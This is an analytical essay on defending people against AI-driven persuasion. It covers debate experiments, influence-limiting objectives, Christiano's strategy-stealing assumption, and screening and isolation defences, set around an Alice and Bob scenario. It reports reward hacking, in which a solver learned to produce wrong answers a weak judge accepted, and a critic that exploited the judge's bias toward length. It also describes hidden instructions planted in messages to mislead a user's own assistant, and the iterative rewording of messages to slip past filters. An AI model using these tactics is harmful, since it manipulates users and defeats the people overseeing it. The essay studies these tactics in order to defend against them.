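| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still encourages quick influence, such as clickbait |
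| Privileged reward | That of one standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the standard |
| ParetoUD | That of every self the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

The paper proposes ParetoUD, which permits a policy π only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Formally, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) must hold for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach, where π₀ means doing nothing and EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of someone in state θ. Among the permitted policies, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another.

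The paper's main result is that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The paper is about an AI's influence on its own user, but the cautious objectives also cause a problem for an AI defending someone against manipulation. They measure influence against what would happen if the AI did nothing. Once Alice's campaign is under way, Bob will join her movement if the AI does nothing, so an AI that stopped the campaign would count as influencing him. The constrained objective would forbid stopping it. ParetoUD would probably forbid it too, because the converted Bob is one of the selves who have to agree, and he would prefer that the AI had left Alice alone.

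Christiano's idealised "what H wants" is closest to the privileged objective. Under it, Bob's AI may resist Alice, and Carroll and colleagues accept such an objective if the chosen standard leads to good behaviour. But that standard is hard to choose, and the AI cannot work out Bob's idealised wants from its own good motives.

Another possible reply is to work out which changes in values are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on this problem, which she calls legitimate value change, and they designed ParetoUD partly to avoid having to solve it. Legitimacy could depend on how a change came about, as well as on what the person was like before and after. This would supply some of the information missing from the numbers. For example, a change might be illegitimate because Alice's AI used several false names, even if Bob was happy with the result. Carroll and colleagues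 also suggest extending the model to directly represent people's preferences about how their own preferences change, which it cannot yet do. But even with a good account of legitimacy, Bob's AI would have to find out how each change came about, and Alice's AI might hide this from it.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of changing preferences. This is a fair point about ordinary help, but it is less reassuring when an adversary can search for the cases where people's ordinary judgement is most confused.

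### Why the defender cannot wait

An AI that is well-motivated but not very capable can handle many uncertainties about values by going slowly. Shah imagined it behaving like a sensible employee who knows which decisions need a manager's approval. It would check with people before doing anything they might find crazy, and take on new kinds of action gradually while people worked out what they wanted. If it understood Bob poorly this year, it could try again next year.

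Dai doubted this was as safe as it sounded, because an AI needs some idea of a person's values to know which actions are drastic or irreversible. His example was a negative utilitarian (someone who cares above all about reducing suffering) who might conclude that all their resources should go towards preventing space colonisation. For that person, spending the resources on anything else could be an irreversible loss. Shah replied that he meant something more like continuing the status quo.

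Good intentions may be enough when nothing gets much worse while the AI waits. But when Alice is attacking, her campaign continues during the wait. Bob's AI can postpone its own irreversible acts but not hers, and she may change Bob permanently. This is why Shah thought that a defender, unlike an AI helping people to understand their values, could not take its time to become competent.

Delay can still help. Bob's AI could ask him to wait a month before giving away his savings. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the persuasive effect had faded after a month. Waiting would protect Bob from a passing enthusiasm, but it would also give Alice's AI another month to persuade him.

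How competent Bob's AI needs to be therefore depends on how competent the attacker is. A modest AI might be enough against a clumsy campaign, but even an excellent one could fail against a better opponent. Bob's AI could improve every year without making him any safer if Alice's AI improved just as quickly.

### A filter and an attacker that adapts

Some invented numbers may help show how hard this is. Suppose Bob receives 1,000 messages a day, 10 of them manipulative. His AI uses a filter that catches 95% of the manipulative messages and wrongly blocks 5% of the others.

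Each day, the filter blocks about 50 of the 990 honest messages (5%) and fewer than 10 manipulative ones, so about five out of every six messages it blocks are honest. One manipulative message still gets through every two days, or about 180 a year. If Bob's AI makes the filter stricter, he will lose more honest messages, perhaps including some from friends who think he should leave Alice's movement, but if it makes the filter looser, more manipulation will reach him.

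Whether 180 messages a year is too many depends on what each one can do. Bob may be fine if the effects fade quickly, but 180 is far too many if a single message can draw him into months of friendly conversation with Alice's AI.

Now suppose that Alice's AI rewords a blocked message and tries again, and that each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one version gets through is just over 50% after 14 versions and about 90% after 45. Alice's AI can also learn from Bob's replies which versions reached him. If it eventually writes messages that the filter cannot distinguish from honest ones, the filter will block only 5% of them, the same rate as for honest messages. About 3,470 manipulative messages will then reach Bob each year, and he will still lose 50 honest ones every day. His AI can retrain the filter, but only with correct labels for the new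 messages.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar adaptation. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind and including Shah, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout as its judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes that marked it correct. The solver improved at first, but as training continued its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

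The result supports the view that a defender's strength is relative to the attacker's. The judge became less reliable because the solver had learned its weaknesses, not because the judge got worse at mathematics. The solver had an easier task than Alice's AI might have, because it received a verdict on every attempt. But Kenton and colleagues could measure the damage by comparing the answers with a key, which Bob's AI does not have.

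### Whether the truth is easier to defend

One reason for optimism is that Bob's AI might not need to be as capable as Alice's if exposing a falsehood is easier than making one convincing. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei relied on this idea in 2018 when they proposed a safety method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human or weaker AI judges which is right. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Bob is in much the same position as a consultancy judge if he hears only from Alice's AI, but closer to that of a debate judge if his own AI can reply.

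*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found in an early test that debate helped judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% after hearing from one adviser and 48% with no help. The researchers also made some AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate in debates, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer.

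These results depended on a tool that marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was correct. Alice's AI may well be making claims that Bob cannot check this way.

Later studies tested whether debate could correct beliefs that people already held. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known technologies, and its debaters had no hidden text to quote from. The table shows the human judges' accuracy in all three studies. For the stories, the first number in each pair is the accuracy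 of judges who had no help, and for the other subjects it is the judges' accuracy before they heard any arguments.

| Subject | With one adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen stories (2024) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| COVID-19 (2025) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Little-known technologies (2026) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The COVID-19 study also shows how badly a single adviser can mislead people. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end of only 49.3% of these sessions. Debate protected people better, at least those with mainstream views. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

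Part of the improvement in the 2026 study may have been a return towards chance, because the people who watched debates started below the 50% that guessing would give, while those with one adviser started at about 50%. The debate group's final accuracy was also not much better than guessing. Still, across the human studies, people did better when they heard from both sides, which gives some support to the idea that Bob's AI could help him by answering Alice's.

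Debate was less reliable when the judge was an AI. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to fall, from about 85% to 79%, but the change was not statistically significant. The accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. No false belief had been planted in these judges beforehand, so some of them abandoned right answers after reading both sides.

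Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation of when debate helps. One AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less after hearing from the critic. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds for people, Bob's AI will help him only if it can spot errors that he would miss and he checks its claims.

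When AI judges discussed a debate among themselves, the true answer also had no dependable advantage, contrary to the belief that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues put three copies of the same model on a panel and used prompts to give some of them true beliefs and others false ones. When one judge disagreed with the other two, it gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive, or that the judges with false beliefs may have held on to them more firmly. The pattern reversed in panels of seven that mixed different models.

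Training a critic can help, but the critic may also learn to mislead the judge. When Kenton and colleagues added one to their mathematics experiment, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. This worked only because they limited the length of the critic's replies. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict them. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials owed much of its advantage over human experts to speed and volume. Alice has no reason to accept a word limit, and she does not have to give Bob's AI a turn to speak.

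The debates also concerned questions with right answers, whereas there is no agreed answer to whether Bob should devote himself to Alice's movement. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) comes closer to his situation because it used subjective questions. AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, even though their arguments against those beliefs scored higher for quality. Speaking second was also a significant advantage. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's apparent outlook over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. A defender that did the same might side with Bob's new views when he most needed someone to question them.

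### When the defender is misled

The evidence on AI judges also matters because Bob's AI has to read Alice's messages to judge them, so they can influence it too. Alice's AI could write a message that Bob would barely notice but which contained false evidence or disguised instructions intended for his AI. If this worked, Bob's AI might approve the campaign or even restate its arguments, while still sincerely trying to help him.

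Bob could then be worse off than with no defender, because he would be less suspicious of a message that his own AI had approved. Other people may use the same model, and a message that misled Bob's copy would probably mislead many of theirs.

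## Whether a capable aligned AI would supply the defence anyway

A more capable assistant would be harder to mislead, and Shah gave economic reasons to expect Bob to have one. He was answering Dai, who had asked in the 2018 exchange why he considered manipulation less urgent. People would be tempted to use unaligned AI if aligned AI cost more or did less, so alignment researchers already have to make aligned AI competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap as the unaligned AI that people could build instead. Shah thought one might then hope to get the defence automatically, because Bob's AI would be about as capable as any AI that tried to manipulate him, and it would use that ability to protect him because it was trying to help him.

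Shah immediately cautioned that defence might be a lot harder than offence, in which case equal capability would not be enough. He also said he had not really thought about the question before.

He also hoped that aligned AIs would run most of the world and leave few opportunities for manipulation. A single unaligned AI might still manipulate everyone, but he thought this could be very hard, especially if superintelligent aligned systems would stop it once they found out. Dai replied, in effect, that even if every AI were aligned, one of them would still work for Alice and could manipulate other people on her behalf.

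The argument from competitiveness has another weak point, because competition mainly rewards what customers can judge. Bob will notice if his assistant writes bad software and switch to a better one, but he will probably be happy with an assistant that fails to detect that someone is manipulating him. He might even prefer it to a stricter one that kept blocking messages he enjoyed. So the market could produce assistants that match Alice's AI at everything customers can check but are much worse at defence. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an undated blog post, describes a similar worry that the usual training methods might make AI much better at convincing people that they got what they wanted than at doing what they want.

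### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano examined a more general reason for hope. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. The danger is that the AI's share will grow. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this to two investors who start with $50 each. One doubles their money every year and the other triples it. After five years, the faster investor has 88% of the total, and that share keeps rising towards 100%.

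The humans can prevent this if they can grow as fast as the AI. They could divide into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, making 100 equal players, counting the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, the players' positions are symmetrical, so each can expect 1% of the final influence and the humans together can expect 99%. This would be true even if one player eventually took everything, since there would be a 99% chance that the winner was a human group. Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor, who had studied coalitions in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

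The argument depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one the opponent could have used. Christiano explained to Dai in the comments that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure had found the unaligned AI's moves, rather than watch the unaligned AI and copy them.

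Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for. This matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI that wants only paperclips does. If the best way to gain influence were to commit to a goal immediately, the AI would lose nothing by committing, while humans would have to guess. Many strategies don't require such a commitment. Christiano noted that if the AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can do exactly the same and put the money in a different bank account. Some strategies depend on numbers, such as preferring to work with people who share one's values. A majority can copy these from a minority, but not the reverse.

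The conclusion is about how much influence each group keeps, not whether its members keep their values. To copy Alice's strategy, Bob's side would have to campaign to win over Alice's followers. If both sides did this equally well, each might keep its share of supporters while many people on both sides ended up with values they would have rejected on reflection. The strategy-stealing assumption could therefore be true without making Bob any safer from manipulation.

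It could also be false, and Christiano described eleven ways it might fail. He considered a failure to solve alignment the most important, because people who cannot build aligned AI cannot use AI to gain flexible influence. Two of the others concern persuasion and would remain even if every human group had a capable aligned AI.

### Persuasion as fragility

An AI built to make paperclips has the same goal whatever happens to the people around it. An aligned AI may have a goal more like "whatever Bob wants", which depends on a living person. Christiano first considered physical threats. The paperclip AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and the aligned AI would have more to lose, partly because it needs humans to survive long enough to work out what they want.

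Persuasion lets an attacker exploit the same weakness without hurting anyone. If Alice changes what Bob wants, his AI will pursue the new aim with all its ability. She gains Bob's support and whatever he has entrusted to his AI, which might include his savings or a company. A more capable AI defends Bob better, but it also makes him a more attractive target, because Alice gains more by converting him.

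Converting Bob would not automatically redirect an AI aligned in Christiano's idealised sense. To avoid being redirected, though, the AI would have to refuse Bob's orders based on its own prediction about an earlier Bob. Christiano thought people could defend themselves more easily by talking to others only in tightly controlled conditions, though they might not accept being so isolated.

In the comments, he raised a related worry that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, without anyone having to defeat them or their assistants. If the AI began with 1% of the world's resources and people gave it another 10%, the symmetry argument would cover at most the remaining 89%.

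### Asymmetric persuasion and simple values

Even if AIs had no goals of their own, some values might be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagined a world where people are more easily convinced of a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", than of complex and subtle values. Holders of the simple ideology could then gain influence by persuading others, and holders of the subtle values couldn't do the same. He credited Dai with emphasising this failure, and thought it ultimately more important than fragility, partly because it could matter before powerful AI exists.

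He did not regard every such change as a loss. He endorsed some kinds of argument and deliberation. To the extent that his own views came from deliberation he would not endorse, he felt more sympathy for future people influenced by increasingly sophisticated arguments. But if someone used a brute-force search to find an argument that could convince a person to maximise the complexity of the future, he would not conclude that it was probably fine for that person to do so.

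In his December 2018 post, Dai's own claim was broader. He thought simple values gave an AI a substantial advantage in protecting its own side as well as in manipulating others. The AI could be unaligned or aligned to users who merely thought their values were simple, so Alice could have this advantage even if she was wrong about her values.

Actors with simple values might have an advantage for a few reasons. A simple value gives the manipulation loop a clear target, whereas checking whether Bob has come to balance a dozen considerations in roughly the right way is much harder. Simple values may also be easier to defend. Someone who is certain of them can ignore every counterargument, but someone who is still working out what matters needs to hear other people's views, including messages that might be manipulative. Christiano also thought that actors with simple, explicit values might find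 it easier to coordinate, because they could agree on a precise compromise instead of designing institutions to govern shared resources.

This advantage limits what copying can achieve. According to *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, copying can fail because people can't work out what the other side is doing or can't do it themselves. For example, a hedge fund may keep its methods secret from a rival, or the rival may lack the engineers to use them. With persuasion, the main difficulty seems to be carrying it out. The manipulation loop is no secret, and Bob's AI could run one. But the loop needs a specific result to score, and people who are unsure of their values can't say precisely what they want others to believe.

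People with complex values could still choose a simple target. For instance, their AIs could persuade people to put off irreversible decisions, or to leave money to a fund that would choose its cause in fifty years. An AI could easily measure its success at either, and the influence gained would be flexible. This seems a good reply to the claim that such people cannot copy the method at all. However, many of them would refuse to manipulate others even for a cautious cause, because they also care that people form their values well. Christiano listed such scruples as another way the assumption could fail. If people strongly prefer not to gain resources in certain ways, rivals without those preferences may pull ahead. He thought this would probably break the assumption unless the majority could agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

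It is still an open question whether simple values spread more easily. The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare simple values with complex ones. "Maximize the complexity of the universe" is easy to state, but hardly anyone believes it. Many large religions and political traditions have complicated teachings, and a value system that addresses many things people already care about might appeal to more people. Dai's claim is more plausible as a claim about what AIs can easily optimise for than as one about what people find attractive.

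### How quickly a small group could grow

An advantage in persuasion could turn a small movement into a majority, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a movement contains 1% of the population, everyone has equal influence, and the movement's AI converts 5% of the people outside it each year. Nobody leaves, and nobody else can copy the method. After t years, the proportion of people still outside is 0.99 × 0.95^t, so the movement contains 23% of the population after five years, 49% after 13, and a majority a few months later. It takes nobody's resources by force, and its AI is no more capable than anyone else's in any other respect.

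This assumes that the movement can reach everyone from the beginning. If its membership could grow by only 5% a year, perhaps because members had to do the persuading, it would need about 80 years to go from 1% to 50%.

The result also changes if others can convert people back. Let x be the movement's share of the population, and b the proportion of its members who leave each year. Each year the movement gains 0.05(1 − x) and loses bx, so its share levels off at 0.05 / (0.05 + b), where gains and losses are equal.

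| Members who leave each year | Movement's share after 13 years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 100% |
| 2% | 44% | 71% |
| 5% | 38% | 50% |
| 10% | 29% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the others convert people back at the same rate of 5%, they keep the movement from gaining a majority, but it still grows to almost half the population because it starts with 99 outsiders to recruit for every member it could lose. To stay at 99%, the others would need the full symmetry of the strategy-stealing argument, which is a much stronger condition than winning converts back at the same rate. Each of their 99 groups would have to recruit for itself as effectively as the movement does. Every group would then lose about as many people as it gained, and the movement would stay at around 1%.

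People may also leave on their own. In the September 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 85% of the AI's effect on political opinions had disappeared after five to ten months. If 85% of the movement's members left each year, it would level off below 6%. A single conversation is probably a poor guide to how long people stay in a movement that keeps talking to them. Still, in this example, a movement that converts people slowly but keeps them does far better than one that converts them quickly and loses them.

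### Respecting a user's mistakes

Bob's own errors may be a further disadvantage. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai argued that people make many kinds of mistakes compared with an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals. He said an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the goals correctly and pursues them with superhuman planning, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit the mistakes. He concluded that being competitive in the long run is in fundamental tension with being corrigible, by which he meant respecting the user's short-term preferences.

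Suppose Bob likes talking to Alice's AI and tells his own AI not to interfere. If his AI obeys, Alice may win him over. If it overrules him, he loses some of his ability to correct it, one of the main safeguards in case it has misunderstood him. An unaligned AI doesn't face this choice because it has no user to defer to.

Christiano replied that Dai had taken "short-term preferences" too literally. He meant something closer to making money for the user while ensuring that the user stays in control of the money, or gaining flexible influence that the user can direct later. He did not mean instructions like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". He also meant preferences on reflection. A user may be unable to tell whether they are in control, so to respect their wish to be in control, an AI has to go by what they would conclude if they understood the situation.

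On this view, the AI doesn't have to follow the user's bad plans. If the user would recognise that other AIs were collecting more useful resources, the user would also think their own AI should collect those resources. Dai doubted that recognising this would be enough. He compared the user to a human playing chess against a superhuman AI, who can see that the opponent is getting better positions but can do nothing about it except hand every decision to another AI that plays directly to win.

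Dai also suspected that Christiano was using a narrow sense of "preferences" to argue that his AI would be safe and a broad one to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow methods Dai quoted from his earlier writing were steps in training, whereas the finished AI would learn from an even smarter AI. Dai said this cleared up a lot for him.

Issa Rice pointed out that a person often disagrees with what they would think after reflection, so an AI that acts on the reflective view is likely to make the present person unhappy. Christiano replied that anyone should prefer an AI that satisfies their actual preferences to any other kind, and that a well-calibrated AI which decided not to defer would be right on average. This is fairly convincing when the AI's errors are random, but less so when Alice's AI can search for situations in which Bob's AI will misjudge him,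 because average accuracy is then a poor guide to accuracy in the cases Bob will actually face.

Christiano's answer therefore resolves part of the tension, because it lets Bob's AI compete for money and other resources without obeying every foolish instruction. To deal with manipulation, though, the AI has to predict Bob's reflective judgement, which is what Alice's campaign makes hardest to predict. Dai noted that an AI that had misread the user's state of mind could start the imagined reflection from the wrong place. If it started from Bob as he was after the campaign, it might conclude that he was right to join the movement.

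### Stopping a minority and judging the assumption

Christiano pointed out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. A society that discovered the 1% movement's campaign could forbid it without inventing an equally effective form of persuasion for more complicated values. Everyone else has a large advantage because the movement starts so small.

To use this advantage, they have to find the campaign, agree that it is manipulative and act while they are still a majority. In the illustration where nobody leaves the movement, they have about 13 years, but the movement already contains almost a quarter of the voters after five. Alice may also not belong to a small minority. If half the population uses AI to influence the other half for its own benefit, many of the people whose votes a ban would need gain from the practice.

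Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true", but that it was close enough to true for people to act as if it were true and then consider the risks from its possible failures. Shah broadly agreed about the situation in the argument. He expected humans to keep at least 99% of resources if alignment were solved and they controlled 99% without fighting among themselves. He was confused about how the world would reach that situation, because he usually worried about cases where people failed to solve alignment and deployed unaligned AIs anyway.

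His condition that humans do not fight among themselves matters for Bob. The 99% in the symmetry argument includes both Bob and Alice, so the human share can stay at 99% even if Alice converts him. That could satisfy someone who cares only about whether humans or unaligned AIs control the future, but anyone who cares about which human values survive, and how people come to hold them, would need a stronger guarantee.

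Later readers found the concept useful but were mostly doubtful about the conclusion. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought the ways the assumption fails help clarify the problems people need to solve. Alex Turner also called the concept useful, though he had not used it himself, and said the list of failures felt like "a grab-bag of considerations". In a poll attached to the post, readers gave the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Of the 23 answers shown, 18 were below 50%, and the median was 28%. The respondents chose to take part and some knew each other's work, so the poll is only a rough indication of opinion among people interested in the subject.

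Lukas Finnveden's grouping of the failures helps explain why persuasion is an awkward case. He put asymmetric persuasion among the failures that occur because some goals are easier to pursue than others. He also put both persuasion failures among those that occur because humans want more than influence, in this case to stay in touch with the rest of the world "without going insane". An aligned AI that was excellent at gaining resources would not necessarily help with either persuasion failure.

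Dai has since suggested, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, that the missing ability may be philosophical. He wrote that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it is going well. He listed such persuasion among several risks that do not involve an AI takeover, and thought it likely that at least one of them could not be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. If he is right about what the defence requires, Bob's AI could match every rival in science and business and still be unable to identify which of Alice's moral arguments should change Bob's mind.

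## Defences that have been proposed

Not every defence requires Bob's AI to judge moral arguments. The simplest is to keep Alice's arguments from reaching him at all.

### Isolation

Bob's AI could block every message from outside and let him meet other people only in settings it controls. This requires a secure boundary but no theory of manipulation. However, the boundary has to keep out people as well as machines, because Bob's friends may be repeating what Alice's AI told them.

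Christiano doubted that people would accept such isolation, and in 2021 he explained what they would lose. People talk to settle their conflicts and to decide together what they want. Others know things that Bob doesn't, and contact with them helps him stay sane and become the person he wants to be. Evaluating a view can also involve hearing the best case for it from someone who believes it. Isolation would preserve Bob's present values but deprive him of much that might have improved them, which is why Dai thought it would harm a person's moral development.

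The damage could also be hard to reverse. Christiano imagined two people who separate and think alone for a long time before they meet again. Either may have decided to treat the other as an opponent, and neither can easily check. He suggested that they could share detailed records of their time apart, or each join a new community built from people with a trusted history, but he called such ideas exotic. One commenter expected that small groups with high mutual trust would keep thinking well but couldn't pass on what they learned, because nobody outside would trust them.

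Isolation from conversation also doesn't protect against other kinds of attack. A commenter on *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* thought a powerful AI that could drive its users to psychosis through chat could likely do so by other means too, since it would probably have plenty of opportunities outside the chat.

A temporary break from Alice's AI is more promising than permanent isolation. In the September 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of an AI's effect on political opinions had faded after five to ten months, so a break of that length might undo much of a brief campaign. Anyone who took one would still need some protection when they came back.

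### Screening

In 2021 Christiano published a story about one way AI alignment might fail. In the story, AI was still good enough to keep most people from encountering hostile content. Dai asked how people could avoid such content without retreating into "an info bubble with trusted AIs and humans". Christiano replied that AIs could screen what reaches a person from the outside world.

Bob would ignore most strangers, as many people already do. Automated systems would read the remaining messages first and tell him what effect each was meant to have, so he could skip it or read it with that in mind. People who wanted his attention would usually have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, and would lose money if they did something he would judge harmful on reflection. Christiano compared this to physical safety in modern societies, where people rarely let unregulated machinery near them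 and somebody is usually liable if it hurts them.

Deposits would help even if the screening were unreliable. Suppose Alice forfeits £10 whenever Bob's AI catches a manipulative message, and it catches half of them, some only after he has read them. Each attempt then costs her £5 on average. This would end mass campaigns that earn pennies per message, but it wouldn't stop Alice if winning Bob over would give her control of his company.

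Christiano also argued that good screening is possible. If Alice's AI chooses a message because it predicts that the message will make Bob do something for a reason he wouldn't endorse, an equally capable AI on Bob's side can make the same prediction. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one.

Dai replied with a harder case, in which he tells his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopts some ideology and begins to spread it, while avoiding anything Christiano's filters might flag. The result could look like an ordinary conversation about philosophy. Dai could think of one filter that might catch it. Christiano's AI could model what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that Dai had been compromised.

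But people also change their minds for good reasons, and the filter would have to predict those changes too. If Dai came to an unexpected conclusion by himself, his AI might warn him that mentioning it would raise his risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought. Early mistakes could also become permanent, because anyone who proposed a correction might be an attacker trying to weaken the filters.

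Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects instead of asking whether someone had compromised the speaker. In a simple case he described, X is the judgement Bob would reach by an ideal process of deliberation, X′ is the judgement he actually reaches, and X″ is his AI's best estimate of X after seeing X′. Alice sends a message to change X′, hoping that X″ will follow. If Bob's AI knows everything that Alice's AI knows, including that she sent the message, she cannot move X″ in a direction she can predict.

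This follows from a general property of good estimates. If an AI can foresee that the next piece of evidence will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. For instance, suppose a message from Alice will make Bob say that he wants to join her movement, whether or not he would want this on reflection. Although Alice has persuaded Bob, his AI learns nothing about X when he says it, and should not change its estimate.

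Christiano acknowledged that reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined the ideal process. An AI that defers to Bob does more than treat his opinions as evidence, and attackers may know things about other people that Bob's AI doesn't.

He then considered an attack in which Alice's AI generates several messages a person might naturally write and sends whichever moves Bob furthest towards her view. Each message is natural, but the choice between them is biased, and the errors accumulate. The persuading AI in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues chose its replies in much the same way.

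Bob's AI might detect this by checking whether the remarks keep pushing him towards Alice's view. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest speaker's remarks are as likely to push Bob away from her view as towards it, and that her AI drafts four such remarks each time and sends the one that pushes him most towards it. At least one of the four will push him towards her view 15 times out of 16. Ten remarks in a row will therefore all push him that way about 52% of the time if they come from Alice's AI, but only about 0.1% of the time if they come from an honest speaker. Such a run is more than 500 times as likely with manipulation as without it.

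However, this calculation assumes that Bob's AI knows how honest remarks would be divided. If Alice's view is correct, an honest and well-informed speaker might also push Bob towards it 15 times out of 16. Christiano recognised that Bob's AI may be unable to tell a biased selection from a discussion that is rationally heading the same way, because it never sees the discarded drafts. He thought this could happen only if the right answer depended on things that other people knew and Bob and his AI did not, or if the AI had to defer to a process that involved other people.

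Dai worried mainly about errors that neither Bob nor his AI could recognise. An argument might rest on a false philosophical claim, and equal intelligence would not help Bob's AI find it if nobody knew which kinds of philosophical reasoning were reliable. Christiano seems right that a capable defender could predict how a message would affect Bob, but it would still have to decide whether Bob ought to let the message influence him.

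By the end of the exchange, Christiano thought they had been discussing two kinds of attack, one that reaches people going about their ordinary business and one that sabotages people trying to answer a moral question together. He wanted people to put off answering moral questions together until the most dangerous period of technological change was over, and until then to have their AIs ignore untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He worried that they would instead go on arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them. He compared the problem to computer security. It did not seem especially hard in principle, but he thought civilisation might be unable to cope with it.

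### Protected deliberation

If people do put off their moral questions, Bob's AI needs a way to act for him in the meantime without taking its aims from whatever Alice has most recently persuaded him of. In 2018 Christiano described an extreme version, in which a person in a box, or perhaps in cold storage, will reflect and grow at their own pace and take control of their resources when they are ready. Alice can't corrupt this person because she can't reach them.

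Christiano's 2021 proposal was gentler. He distinguished deliberation, in which people think and talk about what they want, from competition, in which they make money, run political campaigns or fight wars. Competition favours whichever ideas spread best, so he wanted to keep it from deciding the result of deliberation. In his example, Alice and Bob could pause their competition, but they would have to halt even economic growth that might give one of them an advantage later. He suggested that they "decouple" the two activities instead. Their AIs would compete for them, gather flexible influence and keep them safe. Alice and Bob would take their time deciding what they wanted, then tell their AIs how to use that influence.

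One proposed defence relies on aligned AIs that can compete successfully with any rival while keeping their owners out of the contest. A commenter doubted that this protection would last, because as the world became stranger, the AIs would face choices where they couldn't tell what their owners intended. They would then have to bring the owners back into the contest to ask them.

Christiano himself thought persuasion might make complete decoupling impossible, because the same conversation can be both deliberation and competition. If Alice and Bob deliberate together, each has a reason to filter what they say or play on the other's fears. Each also has a reason to become smarter as fast as possible, even if both would rather go slowly. He did not think intent alignment solved this, and he wasn't sure it had a clean answer.

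The competition in the background can also spoil the deliberation without any manipulation. Alice and Bob might have agreed to treat each other with respect while neither knew who would end up with more power. If they are still talking when it becomes clear that Alice has won, she has less reason to compromise. Christiano suggested that they might avoid learning the result until they had reached an agreement.

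Even complete shelter from Alice would not guarantee that Bob thinks well. Dai suspected that human reasoning improved partly through competition, because groups with better ways of thinking tended to spread them by conquest or example. People also argue partly to win status and allies. Dai didn't know what would motivate people to argue well if AIs took over that struggle, and he feared that their standards of reasoning might drift as randomly as clothing fashions.

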